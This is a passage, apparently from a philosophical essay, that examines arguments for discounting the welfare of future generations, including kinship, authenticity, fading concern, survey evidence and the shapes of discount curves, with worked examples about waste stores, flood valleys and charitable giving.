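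It doesn't allow lower weights, though, even though a community that includes everybody has no living strangers to compare its descendants with. The philosopher Alex Dietz pointed out to Mogensen that the absence of such strangers is an accident. If we discovered unrelated human beings on another planet, we would owe them considerable concern, and we ought not to give our own descendants less. Mogensen thinks it plausible that, leaving aside the chance of extinction, the weight should never drop below 1/500.

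A more basic difficulty with treating humanity as a family is that adding up the reasons of everyone alive needn't produce a declining weight. The drowning case is convincing because each mother's reason to save her own child adds to the other's. But a member of the next generation has two parents among the people alive now, while a member of the second has four grandparents and a member of the third has eight great-grandparents. If each ancestor's extra concern halves with every generation while the number of ancestors doubles, the total stays the same. The collective weight falls only if people's partiality drops by more than half at each step, which perhaps it does.

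Mogensen doesn't claim that a group automatically inherits its members' reasons. A group that includes Kasei's parents isn't one of his parents, so it can't have a parent's reason to save him. Mogensen leaves open how the group gets its reasons and whether they give any individual a reason to help do what the group should do. He is also unsure whether the world community consists of eight billion people, who have no procedure for making decisions together, or of the states that signed the United Nations climate convention, which have one. In either case, a single government choosing between foreign aid and emissions cuts is not the world community, and its citizens are still unrelated to most of the people it could help.

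### What we may do and what we must do

In Mogensen's view, a generation is permitted, but not required, to favour itself over its descendants. Nobody blames parents who go without so that their children can have more, so a generation may give its descendants' welfare more weight than its own.

In choices between nearer and more distant descendants, Mogensen thinks people must show some partiality to their closer relatives, but much less than they are allowed to show. A parent who buys a child an expensive present instead of giving to charity treats the child's welfare as hundreds or thousands of times as important as that of children in extreme poverty. We allow parents to do this but don't require it, though we might criticise a parent who gave their own child no extra weight. The discount on later generations therefore has a small compulsory part and a larger optional one. Only the compulsory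 part could oblige a government to put nearer generations first, and Mogensen doesn't say how large it is. It is also unclear who could apply the optional part on behalf of eight billion people who disagree about whether to do so.

### Communities that fade

Other ties might also weaken over time, such as membership of de-Shalit's moral community. A community can include people who are not related to each other, so a childless woman in Denmark could have a tie to the Danes of the next century. If shared values hold the community together, the tie will weaken as those values change. That might happen quickly after a revolution and slowly in a settled society, so a fixed yearly discount rate would not match it.

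Mogensen also considers a weaker bond, that of shared experience. Soldiers who fought in the same war often feel solidarity even if they never met, and people who lived through the same recession and civil wars might owe each other something similar. He thinks any duty this creates must be very weak, and that only kinship is strong enough to support a significant discount.

Stefan Riedener thinks even kinship is too weak to answer the argument from numbers. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, he points out that we owe a good deal to people with whom we have no special relationship, and that the chance to help a quadrillion such people alive today would outweigh almost anything else. Kinship, friendship, gratitude and shared membership can explain why we care more about some people than about strangers. But resisting the argument requires a reason to care less about people in the far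 future than about living strangers, and none of these provides one. Riedener offers two reasons of his own.

### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener uses "the far future" to mean ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, and he counts people of the next couple of centuries as roughly our contemporaries. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of good things, such as friendship, achievement and virtue, whose value doesn't depend only on pleasure or desire. He also assumes that lives in the far future will be so different from ours that we can't know what these good things will be.

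Riedener's first argument concerns authenticity. Leah teaches Zen in Melbourne but finds meditation tedious, has never experienced the clarity of mind she recommends, and feels at home only in her modern dance classes. He says her life is inauthentic because she acts for the sake of something whose value she doesn't appreciate, and he thinks working for the far future has the same fault. Our descendants might, for example, sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. Somebody who tried to promote this art today would be like a diner who has lost her sense of taste and compliments the chef on the soup. We don't actually know what arts they will have, so we can only try to promote whatever will make their lives go well. A donor to Oxfam doesn't know whom she will help either, but she knows what sort of thing makes their lives good.

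Riedener's second argument is about meaning in life. In the example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting daughter, Imani, with great care. Imani flourishes, and at fifty she finds Egan, who says that her good life gives as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's. Riedener thinks he is wrong, even if Egan could have predicted how well Imani would do. The things that make her life good, such as her passion for the accordion, express Djamila's concerns and talents but hardly Egan's. Someone whose investment in AI safety now makes possible a marvellous life in a million years is in Egan's position. Riedener concludes that, because we have reason to live authentic and meaningful lives, we generally have more reason to help contemporaries, including strangers, than people in the distant future.

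A longtermist can answer the argument from authenticity by rejecting either of its assumptions. Riedener admits that if only pleasure and pain matter, we can understand perfectly well what we are trying to bring about. Or perhaps several things are good, but they take new forms without changing in kind. People a hundred thousand years ago knew what company was, even though they could not have imagined a video call. Riedener replies that someone who finds Schoenberg's music unnerving and promotes it only because it is art is still inauthentic. That seems right about music but less convincing about hunger, fear or pain. These are a large part of what anyone would want to spare future people, and we appreciate how bad they are well enough to want them prevented wherever they occur.

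Riedener also considers that our descendants may live much as we do. Even if the chance is only one in ten thousand, an act expected to affect a quadrillion people would still be expected to affect a hundred billion people like us. He answers that our descendants are very unlikely to live as we do, and that the argument from meaning doesn't depend on their living differently. But a one-in-ten-thousand chance is already very small, and a hundred billion is more than ten times the number of people alive today.

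One could drop both assumptions and object more broadly that a morality that ignores our own place in history is too detached from the people it is supposed to guide. That objection would count just as much against equal concern for strangers in distant countries today, so it gives no particular reason to favour contemporaries.

The argument from meaning is harder to answer, but it is about how a person's life goes. Riedener's main example is whether the United States should spend money on helping Ukraine or on AI safety, and a treasury doesn't have a life that could become less meaningful. Its officials do, but an engineer who checks a waste seal for the people of 2326 needn't feel any more alienated than one who checks a bridge for drivers she will never meet. Riedener's other example is Kaya, a politician devoted to improving schools in Eritrea, who could do slightly more good by becoming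 a consultant and giving money to help animals on Chinese factory farms. He thinks it admirable for her to stay, out of concern for her fellow Eritreans and not for herself. That seems plausible, but much of its plausibility comes from her loyalty to fellow citizens, and the argument needs to cover strangers too.

He thinks that at least sometimes no number of far-future people should override our concern for contemporaries, though he can't say exactly when. He doesn't try to express this conclusion as a discount factor, because a large enough future population would outweigh any fixed discount. He also thinks we should spend much more on the far future than we do, and objects only to letting it settle every decision.

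### How much partiality would be enough?

Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, shows why a fixed factor is such a weak defence against large numbers. He examines a proposal by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that lets each person give extra weight to their own interests. In its simplest form, morality requires an act of person i only if it maximises

V = uᵢ + (1/k) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ

where uᵢ is her own welfare, the sum covers the welfare of everyone else, and k says how many times more she may count herself. A k of 1,000 means she needn't give up her life to save fewer than 1,000 others. The weight 1/k applies to strangers now as well as later, so this isn't a time preference, but it raises the same problem of scale.

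If a billion people are alive at any time during the next billion years, about 10^16 people will live in total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point then saves 100 million lives in expectation. If somebody could reduce the risk by slightly more than this by sacrificing her life, she would be free to refuse only if she may value her life at over 100 million times a stranger's. Mogensen also considers estimates that give a 1% chance to humanity spreading to the stars and to minds running on computers. On these estimates, she would be free to refuse to make a barely perceptible reduction in risk only if she may value her life at over 10^20 times a stranger's. But then she may also refuse to run a one in ten billion risk of death, which is less than the risk of an ordinary drive to the supermarket, to save all eight billion people alive today.

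Economists face the same difficulty when they ask how much a generation should save. In a simple model with equal-sized generations and a constant return on capital, the best share of output to save is approximately (r − δ)/(ηr), where r is the return on capital. With a return of 4%, η at 1 and δ at 0.1% to allow for extinction, the present generation should save 97.5% of its output. Stern and others object that the model leaves out productivity growth that would happen anyway, but in a more realistic version by James Mirrlees, the best savings rate was still as high as half of net income. Lowering the simple model's result to 25% would require a δ of 3%, which would make people 500 years from now count for less than one two-millionth as much as we do. Kinship can't justify a discount anywhere near that steep. Mogensen accepts that present people may have to make very large sacrifices, though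 he mentions other ways of limiting them.

Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper explains why asking each generation to do only its fair share, meaning what it would have to do if everyone did their part, would increase the demand rather than reduce it. If all later generations also worked to preserve and improve the world, the future would be longer and better, so there would be even more reason to make sure that it happens.

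Instead of discounting, Parfit preferred a cap on how much anyone has to give up. The cap works better because it applies no matter how many people would benefit. But a government can use it only to decide when it has spent enough on others, not whether to spend the next million on people now or on people later.

That choice depends on the size of the weight. With a floor of 1/500, the asteroid system would cost $200,000 for the equivalent of one present life, about fifty times as much as bednets. But the £10,000 donation to reduce the risk from artificial intelligence would still be worth twenty present lives, compared with about four from the best near-term charities. The charities would do better only if distant people counted for less than 1/2,500 as much as people now. By Mogensen's test, we could accept a weight that low only if we would also save one member of our own community rather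 than 2,500 living strangers.

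## If reasons depend on what people care about, do they weaken with distance?

Family ties can at most justify favouring relatives. A broader argument for discounting relies only on the fact that most people care less about strangers in 2326 than about strangers today.

1. A person has a reason to help somebody only so far as helping serves something that she cares about.
2. People care less about others the later those others live.
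3. So people have less reason to help others the later those others live.

The reasons in the first premise are attitude-dependent, like the stamp collector's reason to cross town. The conclusion implies that an official who feels little for the people of 2326 has little reason to spend money on sealing their waste store, even if later welfare is worth no less, and that she need not be overlooking anything.

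### Where the premises come from

The second premise goes back at least to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume observes that things near us in space or time strike the imagination almost as forcefully as things we perceive, while remote things appear "in a weaker and more imperfect light". He infers that remote things also move the will less. He notes that people ignore talk of their own condition in thirty years but listen to talk of tomorrow. *Notes on Hume's Treatise* adds that Hume thought the effect considerably stronger for time than for space.

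Hume is describing what moves people, though, and he doesn't approve of all of it. Later in the *Treatise* he treats the preference for whatever is close as a weakness, and he thinks people set up governments partly to protect themselves from it. An official who cited Hume to excuse her indifference to people in 2326 would be defending a weakness that he thought her office existed partly to correct.

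The first premise is close to a view the philosopher Bernard Williams defended in *Internal and External Reasons*. Williams holds that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already motivates her, could lead her to want to do it. Her reasons can therefore differ from her present wants. A man who wants gin and mistakes a glass of petrol for it has no reason to drink the petrol. Deliberation can also create new motives, for instance when someone properly imagines what a choice would bring about.

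Sharon Street, another philosopher, defends a related view called constructivism. She thinks reasons don't exist independently of the attitudes of creatures who value things. On her view, a consideration is a reason for someone if treating it as one survives scrutiny in light of that person's other values.

On either view, a weak feeling doesn't prove that the reason is weak. Suppose the official thinks it wrong to poison anyone, whenever they live. Then her own values give her a reason to seal the store, even if she feels little concern for people living in 2326. The argument works only for someone who remains unconcerned after this kind of reflection.

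### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known objection to attitude-dependence is about a man who never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He plans sensibly for the other six days of the week, and he minds pain as much as anyone while he is feeling it. If a surgeon offers him a mildly painful operation on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday, he picks Tuesday. He has no false beliefs and knows how much it will hurt. Parfit thinks he plainly has a reason to choose Wednesday. If Parfit is right, the first premise is false, since nothing the man now cares about gives him that reason.

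Street argues that the man is coherent, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out part of her reply. If his preferences flip at midnight, so that he regrets the booking on Tuesday, Street points out that his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict, with Monday's self plotting to make Tuesday's self suffer. If he instead stayed indifferent during the operation, it would be unclear whether he was in agony at all. More broadly, she argues that he strikes us as irrational because a human being who talked like this would almost certainly be confused. A creature who really had these attitudes, consistently and with full understanding, would be so unlike us that our reactions to him would prove little.

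Anyone who defends discounting by saying that reasons depend on what people care about has to accept that reasons could stop abruptly as well as fade. A coherent person who cared about everybody born before 2100 and nobody born afterwards would have no reason to spare the later people agony. The midnight case is uncomfortably similar. Someone who doesn't care on Monday what happens to him after midnight can at least claim that he is ruining his own Tuesday, but the official is indifferent to what happens to other people, who will never share his indifference.

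### Caring less by mistake

Someone who accepts the first premise can still criticise fading concern as an error by the agent's own standards. The economist Arthur Pigou, whom Lloyd quotes, thought that a person who discounts her own future has a defective "telescopic faculty", and Ramsey blamed weak imagination. Critics of discounting use these explanations as a debunking argument, one that undermines an attitude by explaining it. If people care less about distant suffering only because they picture it dimly, picturing it clearly would make them care more, and Williams's kind of deliberation would restore the reason.

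Some evidence for this comes from how people think about themselves. Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same experience now, and others suggesting that people often picture their later selves somewhat as they would another person. But he doubts that weak imagination explains the choice in Bunker, his case of the two missiles, because both towns are full of strangers. When he asks people to suppose that little will change in seventy years, so that the residents of Town Two are just as easy to picture, many still want to save the smaller town.

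Lloyd also cites one survey in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs were less inclined to discount for society, and another that found no link between private impatience and support for future-oriented policies. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung mentions philosophers who think time bias typically disappears when we consider what we want for others.

These findings weaken both the debunking argument and the second premise. If people are impatient mainly on their own behalf, Hume's example of a man who ignores what his condition will be in thirty years is weak evidence about concern for strangers. Telling people that two towns are alike doesn't guarantee that they imagine both equally well. A fairer test would have people picture Town Two in more detail and count how many still chose Town One.

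Fading concern can also defeat the agent's own aims. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives the example of Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she treats a unit on Thursday as worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. That leaves her with 40 and 90. By Tuesday, Wednesday is only a day away and she has become impatient, so she treats a unit on Thursday as worth 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday. She gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. Having agreed to both trades, she ends with 50 on each day, ten fewer than she started with.

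Alice could have avoided this by discounting at a constant rate, or not at all. Ahmed uses her case to argue against Parfit's idea that people can rationally care less about their distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits will connect them to the person they will be then. Some of these connections are short-lived, such as the memory of an ordinary morning, while others, such as character traits, may last for decades. Once the short-lived ones have gone, the rest fade more slowly. Concern that tracks these connections therefore falls fast at first and slowly later, as Alice's does.

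Parfit's idea can't support a discount on strangers anyway, because no memories connect the official with strangers in either century. But a donor who divides her money between saving lives at two dates can fall into Alice's trap if a given delay bothers her more when it is close. She would then save fewer people at both dates, which is a mistake by her own standards. She could correct it by adopting any constant δ, including zero, so the argument doesn't determine how much she should care.

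### Is impatience permissible?

Lowry and Peterson defended a permission to prefer the sooner option against Johansson and Rosenqvist. This permission is more modest than the argument from fading concern. They compare two equal values to equal weights on kitchen scales. If the choice is between saving 1,000 people now and saving 1,000 in 2326, a preference for the sooner option may decide it. If the later option would save 10,000, the preference would have to outweigh the extra 9,000.

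Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, uses a choice of cookies to illustrate the wider disagreement. You would rather have one cookie now than two tomorrow, but you would rather have two in eight days than one in seven. Time neutralists, as Greene calls them, object to the first preference because you are giving up pleasure for mere nearness, which they consider arbitrary. Social scientists usually object only to holding both preferences, because in seven days you will want to change your mind. Permissivists don't think either preference, or holding both, is irrational.

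Craig Callender, a permissivist, argues that pure time preferences don't exist, because real people who want something sooner are also ageing, expecting to die and noticing the world change around them. Greene answers that a preference needn't be pure to be open to criticism. If someone wants the cookie now partly because it might go stale and partly because now is sooner, the second reason is still arbitrary. Greene thinks the remaining dispute is over whether we can ever criticise what people prefer, or only whether their preferences are consistent. If we can criticise what they prefer, he says, we should be time neutralists. Anyone who thinks the Tuesday man is making a mistake already accepts that such criticism is possible.

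In the cookie case, the person who chooses is also the one who goes without the second cookie. That people may accept less pleasure for themselves in order to have it sooner doesn't mean they may let 10,000 other people die.

### What my reason can justify to you

Suppose that the official, after full reflection, still cares only slightly about the people of 2326. Her attitude doesn't give us a discount rate for public policy, because her colleague may care about those people as much as about anyone. He then has a strong reason to seal the store, and on this theory neither of them is making a mistake. Like the appeal to kinship, the argument therefore gives different people different values of δ, and the government has no feelings of its own that would determine which one to use. The claim that *our* reasons weaken by 1% a year may be true of hardly anybody.

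A person can also lack any reason to help somebody without being justified in harming them. A factory owner who cares nothing for the village downstream, and fears no penalty, may have no attitude-dependent reason to filter his waste, but few people would conclude that he is justified in poisoning the village. Williams himself thought that we can call a man cruel or selfish even if nothing he cares about gives him a reason to change.

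So subjectivism gives time no special role, whether or not it excuses the factory owner. A subjectivist can keep her theory of reasons and still condemn him, but then she can equally condemn a generation that leaves a leaking waste store behind. If she lets his indifference excuse him, indifference will also excuse people who don't care about foreigners or about some minority in their own country.

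### Moller's case for delaying aid

An argument about famine relief suggests that people strongly prefer to help those in danger now. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, assumes that preventing a death later is just as important as preventing one today, and that there will still be people in poor countries to save in the foreseeable future. Medicines, wells and transport tend to get cheaper, and invested money grows. On these assumptions, a donor's $100 will save more people later than it can now, so she should bank it and let people die in the meantime. She may even benefit from waiting, by buying a mansion that will rise in value, living in it for thirty years and leaving the proceeds to charity.

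Moller considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Saving people now may make the next generation healthier and more productive, but that only adds to what is lost by waiting, and the benefits of waiting may still be greater. The argument also need not imply that the donor should wait for ever, because in a few centuries there may be few easily preventable deaths left, and a trust that is due to pay out in a thousand years may never help anyone. The problem isn't confined to people who want to maximise the good. Anyone who means to give a fixed sum to strangers has reason to help as many as possible, unless she has a special relationship to present strangers that she lacks with future ones. Lloyd's overlapping regions were an attempt to identify such a relationship.

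Moller suspects that people resist the argument mainly because saving those who are dying now seems more urgent. He says it is "much harder than is sometimes appreciated" to believe that moral reasons don't weaken over time. But he aims to explain the case for delay, not to vindicate it. He warns that anyone who treats present lives as more urgent will find it harder to say why we shouldn't use up scarce resources at our successors' expense.

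If waiting lets a donation save 5% more lives each year, waiting is still better with a δ of 1% or 2%. Giving now is better only if δ is above 5%, and even at 5%, one death today counts as much as about three million deaths in three hundred years. Someone who is sure that we should feed the hungry today needs a reason other than δ, such as doubt that the delayed donation will ever reach anyone.

### What people say when asked

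The second premise is a claim about what people care about, so surveys can test it. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) report surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. They asked whether the government should choose a pollution-control programme that would save 100 lives now or an equally expensive one that would save, for example, 200 lives in 25 years. They varied the delay and the number of later lives, then asked a follow-up question to narrow down how many later lives each person would accept in place of one now.

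In a survey published in 2003, Shane Frederick asked 401 people similar questions but used several formats. In one, people said how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324.

| Survey | Delay | Later lives the median respondent equated with one now | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 5 years | 2.3 | 17% |
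| Cropper and colleagues | 25 years | 6 | 7% |
| Cropper and colleagues | 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |
| Frederick | 100 years | 3.2 | 1.2% |

The rates in the earlier surveys fall steeply as the delay grows, which is the pattern that causes Alice's problem. They also reflect more than pure time preference. Cropper and colleagues asked people in Washington who had always chosen to save lives now why they did so. 31% said that technological progress would provide ways to save people later, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to a pure time preference.

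Respondents also disagreed widely. 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 a century from now. But about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

Frederick's own results depended heavily on the question. According to Lloyd, 64% of respondents called a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years "equally bad", which looks like a δ of zero. When asked about generations, 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present generation and none later. But 54% preferred a programme that saves 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to one that saves 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although it saves ten fewer people. If someone cares only about how many people are saved and when, that choice makes sense if her δ is above 0.8%.

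Lloyd thinks the survey on balance supports his view that nearness strengthens our duties. People who call two deaths equally bad may be judging outcomes, and could still think we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Likewise, people who spread the benefits over three generations may value equality more than nearness in that case. Frederick was more doubtful about the answers that favoured discounting. He suspected that merely asking people to choose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later suggests to them that they ought to discount, and that some doubted the later lives would be saved.

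Frederick's doubts seem fair, and the choice of question has large consequences. If people discount at a constant 1.2%, the 10,000 people the waste seal would save in 300 years count for fewer than 300 present lives, and the government should save the 1,000 living people instead. If people mean it when they call the deaths equally bad, the government should fund the seal.

A later British survey found little sign that people favour their own generation. In *Do people favour policies that protect future generations*, a representative sample of nearly 10,000 people chose among policies for saving lives and preventing floods. Only a minority chose the policy that most benefited their own generation, and most preferred policies that did as much or more for later generations.

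In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) measured how far into the future people's concern extends. They asked 499 Americans to place the present generation and each of the next fifty, counting 25 years per generation, inside or outside a set of circles of moral concern. On average, people's concern ended after 28 generations, or about 700 years.

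Few people are close to that average. Answers could range only from 0 to 50, and their standard deviation was 21, close to the largest possible for that average, so many respondents must have been near one end or the other. We also can't infer a discount rate from a horizon, because a constant δ of 1% still gives people 700 years away about a thousandth of the weight of people now, and that weight never reaches zero.

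Some people report that their concern does not weaken with distance. *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, by Syropoulos, Law and Young, cites earlier research in which 23.5% of people agreed strongly with longtermist principles for both nearer and remoter futures. Its own studies, with 4,032 participants, found that such people also expressed more moral regard for people alive today than other participants did. This suggests that caring about the far future does not mean caring less about the present. But these participants could place everybody in the innermost circle of moral concern without giving anyone up, whereas Cropper and colleagues made their respondents choose who would live. People may sincerely care about both groups and still put the present first when they can save only one.

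Experts disagree as well. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median answer for δ was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the most common answer was zero. At the median rate, the 10,000 people whom the waste seal would save count for about 2,200 present lives, so the government should fund the seal. In a 2023 follow-up, Frikk Nesje and colleagues found that economists and philosophers broadly agreed on climate policy, but for different reasons.

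### Why a government might want the figures anyway

Surveys can't settle how much people in 2326 matter, but a government may have other reasons to find out what its citizens think. *Valuing the future* (2003) gives the traditional argument from welfare economics that if people's preferences count, and people prefer the present to the future, then policy has to reflect this. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that Ramsey objected to δ but kept it in his formulas, partly because a theory of how much a society should save has to take account of its members' actual preferences.

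This is partly right. A minister spends other people's money, and if she applied her own δ to a public project, whether zero or 2%, she would be imposing a private moral view on citizens who may reject it. She also can't protect a waste store for three centuries without the support of later governments, which voters can withdraw. But voters can consent only for themselves, so a majority's indifference to the people of 2326, who have no vote, doesn't mean those people have agreed to be poisoned.

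The appeal to democracy also doesn't clearly favour a high δ. If people's impatience about their own affairs is unrelated to their views on public policy, as the studies Lloyd cites suggest, then interest rates and savings are poor evidence of how much voters want the government to discount future people. Asking voters about policy directly would be better. When Law and colleagues did this, their respondents on average wanted elected officials to keep about 16 generations in mind, or roughly 400 years.

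A separate group of 499 Americans guessed the average answer would be about 13. In The Conversation (2026), Law and Syropoulos suggest that people who support long-term policies may stay quiet because they wrongly assume most others don't share their view. If they are right, a politician who judges public opinion by what people say aloud will plan less far ahead than her voters want.

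## Can any rule for reducing the weight avoid unacceptable results?

Anyone who counts distant people for less, whether because of nearness, kinship or fading concern, needs a rule for how the weight falls over time. The simplest rule reduces it at a constant annual rate, δ. If δ is 1%, saving one person now is worth more than saving a billion people about 2,070 years from now. If δ is 0.1%, the same is true after about 20,700 years. A Roman in 50 BC who applied a δ of 1% would have had to save one neighbour rather than a billion people alive in 2026.

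Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, even though he defends discounting. He thinks we should never save one person today over a billion future people, however far in the future they live, though he notes that some writers might disagree.

A constant rate also limits the total weight of the future, however long it lasts. If the population stays the same size, all future years together count for as much as 1/δ present years, which is 100 years at a rate of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. At 1%, everything after the year 3026 counts for less than two days of the present. A planner using that rate would rather let humanity end in 3026 than have everyone alive now lose two days of life.

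### Why anyone would keep the rate constant

Economists have a reason for using a constant rate despite these results. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, traces it to a 1955 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz asked when someone who re-examines a plan as time passes will keep endorsing it, and concluded that she will do so only if she discounts at a constant rate.

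To see why, let Δ(t) be the weight on welfare t years from the moment of decision. Today, welfare in t years is worth Δ(t) times as much as welfare now. But someone who compared the same two dates from i years earlier would see them as i and i + t years away, so for her the ratio would be Δ(i + t)/Δ(i). She and we will agree about every possible trade only if the two ratios are equal:

Δ(i + t) = Δ(i) · Δ(t)

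The weight for two delays combined must therefore be the product of their separate weights. If a delay of fifty years halves the weight, another fifty must halve it again, and after 1,500 years, or thirty halvings, it is below one billionth. So a planner who discounts for distance from the present and never wants to change her plans must accept that one life now can outweigh a billion later.

There is one exception, which Callender takes from the economist Eric Rasmusen. Discount rates can vary without causing any change of plan if they are tied to calendar dates instead of distance from the present. Somebody could discount at 5% a year during the 2030s and 10% during the 2040s, and keep those rates whenever she reconsidered her plans. In principle, a government could avoid the result about a billion lives this way. It could give welfare in 2026 a weight of 1, lower the weight to 0.1 by 2300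 and keep it there for ever, with every later government using the same schedule.

But this would permanently favour the people of 2026. A government in 2300 would have to give its own citizens the same weight as people a million years later, while still counting our welfare ten times as much as either group's. The reasons for discounting considered so far can't support that, because people in 2300 will be as near to themselves in time, and as closely related to their children, as we are to ourselves and our children.

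### A weight with a floor

Lloyd gives up the constant rate and lets the weight level off at the floor set by our general duty to save people. He doesn't give a formula, but this one has the right shape:

Δ(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 · exp(−0.02t)

The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.43 after fifty years and 0.22 after a hundred. It never drops below 0.1, so one life now can never outweigh more than ten later ones.

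Suppose a government can protect only one of two valleys from flooding. Protecting the first will save 100 people. Protecting the second will save 150, but it will flood fifty years after the first. The table shows how much each group counts, depending on how far away the first flood is.

| Years until the first flood | 100 people in the first valley | 150 people in the second valley |
|---|---|---|
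| 0 | 100 | 65 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| 200 | 11.6 | 15.9 |

If the floods are due in 2226 and 2276, a government in 2026 will plan to save the 150. Its successors will agree until about 2122, when the first flood is 104 years away, and from then on they will want to save the 100.

Such a change of plan can lead to needless deaths, much as Alice's growing impatience reduced her well-being. Suppose a fund already exists to protect the first valley. The government of 2026 diverts it to the second, and the cost of doing so reduces the number it will save there from 150 to 140. In 2200 another government diverts it back, and that cost reduces the number it will save in the first valley from 100 to 90. Each government has followed the formula correctly, since the 140 count for more than the 100 in 2026 and the 90 count for more than the 140 in 2200. Yet together they have let ten people in the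 first valley die for nothing, when a government at any date would have preferred to save all 100.

Economists regard this kind of exploitability as a serious fault, but Callender reports that people still dispute whether changing one's plans in this way is irrational. Those who call it irrational assume that nothing has happened in the meantime to justify the change.

### The archaeologist and the cancer researcher

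Lloyd defends such changes of plan with a story about a morally perfect man who inherits some money. His wife is an archaeologist who has devoted her life to ancient Mesopotamia, so he decides to set up a foundation to support a museum of her discoveries. A reliable oracle then tells him that she will die in several decades and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. Once he remarries, his strongest duties will be to his second wife, and he will have good reason to spend the money on her research instead.

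Lloyd thinks the man now has some reason to write a charter that permanently commits the foundation to the museum. Or he might promise his first wife that the money will stay there, which would give his later self a duty to keep the promise. He also has reasons to preserve his freedom to meet later duties, so it may be best to commit only part of the money. Whatever he does, his duties will change in a way he can foresee, and this doesn't make him irrational or bad.

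The story shows that duties can change predictably. But the man's duties change because one marriage ends and another begins, whereas the people in the two valleys form no new relationship with anyone as the floods approach. They only become nearer in time. The comparison will persuade only someone who already agrees with Lloyd that nearness is itself the kind of relationship that can change duties.

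As Mogensen argued, reversals are easier to defend when different generations make the decisions. The government of 2026 can also avoid the ten deaths if it anticipates what its successors will do, either by leaving the fund alone or by putting the money beyond their reach. The more conscientious its successors are, the more reason it has to bind them, because conscientious successors are certain to switch. And many decisions about the distant future, such as letting a species die out, cannot be reversed anyway.

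### How low would the floor have to be?

A more serious problem for Lloyd is the number of people who may live in the future. If we expect 10^14 people, a floor of 0.1 means that together they count for at least as much as 10^13 present people, over 1,000 times the number alive today. A planner with a constant δ of 1% would give almost no weight to a catastrophe in ten thousand years. If she adopts this floor to avoid that result, the distant future will dominate her decisions again.

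She could lower the floor. At 1/500, the future population counts for about 25 times as much as the present one. The two count equally at about 1/12,500, where saving one person now is as important as saving 12,500 distant people. But estimates of the future population vary by far more than a factor of 25. Lloyd quotes an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which suggests 10^24 future people if humanity settles just 0.01% of the solar systems in the Milky Way for a billion years. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of this would raise the expected number to 10^15, and the floor would have to fall to about 1/125,000 for the two populations to count equally. If the floor has to change whenever astronomers revise their estimates, it can't represent what we owe to each person.

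How best to spend money depends on how much a donation can change, not simply on the size of the future population. Lloyd bases his figure of 1/500 on this. He takes an estimate that reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs between $0.10 and $100 for each year of life gained. At the low end, a seventy-year life costs $7, so a donor with $3,500 can either add 500 future lives in expectation or, on the figures Lloyd uses, save one person from malaria. Nearly all the future lives are so distant that their weight is close to the floor. The donor should therefore save the person from malaria if the floor is more than slightly below 1/500, which Lloyd finds reasonably plausible.

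At the top of the range, saving a future life costs $7,000, and malaria is the better cause even without discounting. But if someone found a way to reduce the risk at a tenth of the lowest cost, the floor would have to be below 1/5,000 for malaria to remain the better cause. With a floor of 0.1, even the asteroid system would save the equivalent of one present life for only $4,000, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for bednets. So 1/500 is the point at which, on one estimate of costs, reducing the risk stops being the better cause. Lloyd also needs it to be a believable account of how much less we owe distant strangers, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think it is.

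### Falling to zero, but slowly

A constant rate and a floor aren't the only options. Callender discusses a family of curves, called hyperbolic, that psychologists use to describe how people actually discount. One of the simplest is

Δ(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.01t)

Under this rule, the weight falls to a half after a hundred years, about a tenth after a thousand and about a ten-thousandth after a million. One life today would outweigh a billion future lives only if those lives were about a hundred billion years away, long after the Earth has become uninhabitable. A disaster that killed ten billion people a million years from now would still count for about as much as a million deaths today.

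The rule also keeps the future's total weight small. A billion years with a constant population would count as much as about 1,600 years at present weight, compared with 100 million years under the formula with a floor of 0.1. A planner could use the rule to give distant catastrophes real weight without making every decision depend on the far future.

But it has problems of its own. Because the rate isn't constant, planners will change their minds, as they would under Lloyd's rule. After about 50,000 years the weight also falls below even 1/500, and it keeps falling. Anyone who believes in a general duty to save people, as Lloyd does, has to say at what point that duty becomes too weak to be credible. The curve's convenient totals don't show that it correctly describes what we owe anyone, and neither kinship nor nearness gives a reason to choose it.

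### If the future never ends

Some economists argue that a planner who expects an endless future has no coherent way of treating all generations equally. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond developed the argument in the 1960s, and Arrow accepted it. It asks four things of a planner:

1. She can rank any two endless futures.
2. Her rankings are consistent, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
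3. If one future is better for some generation and worse for none, she ranks it higher.
4. Her rankings are continuous. If a series of equally good futures gets closer and closer to another future, for every generation at once, then that future is equally good too.

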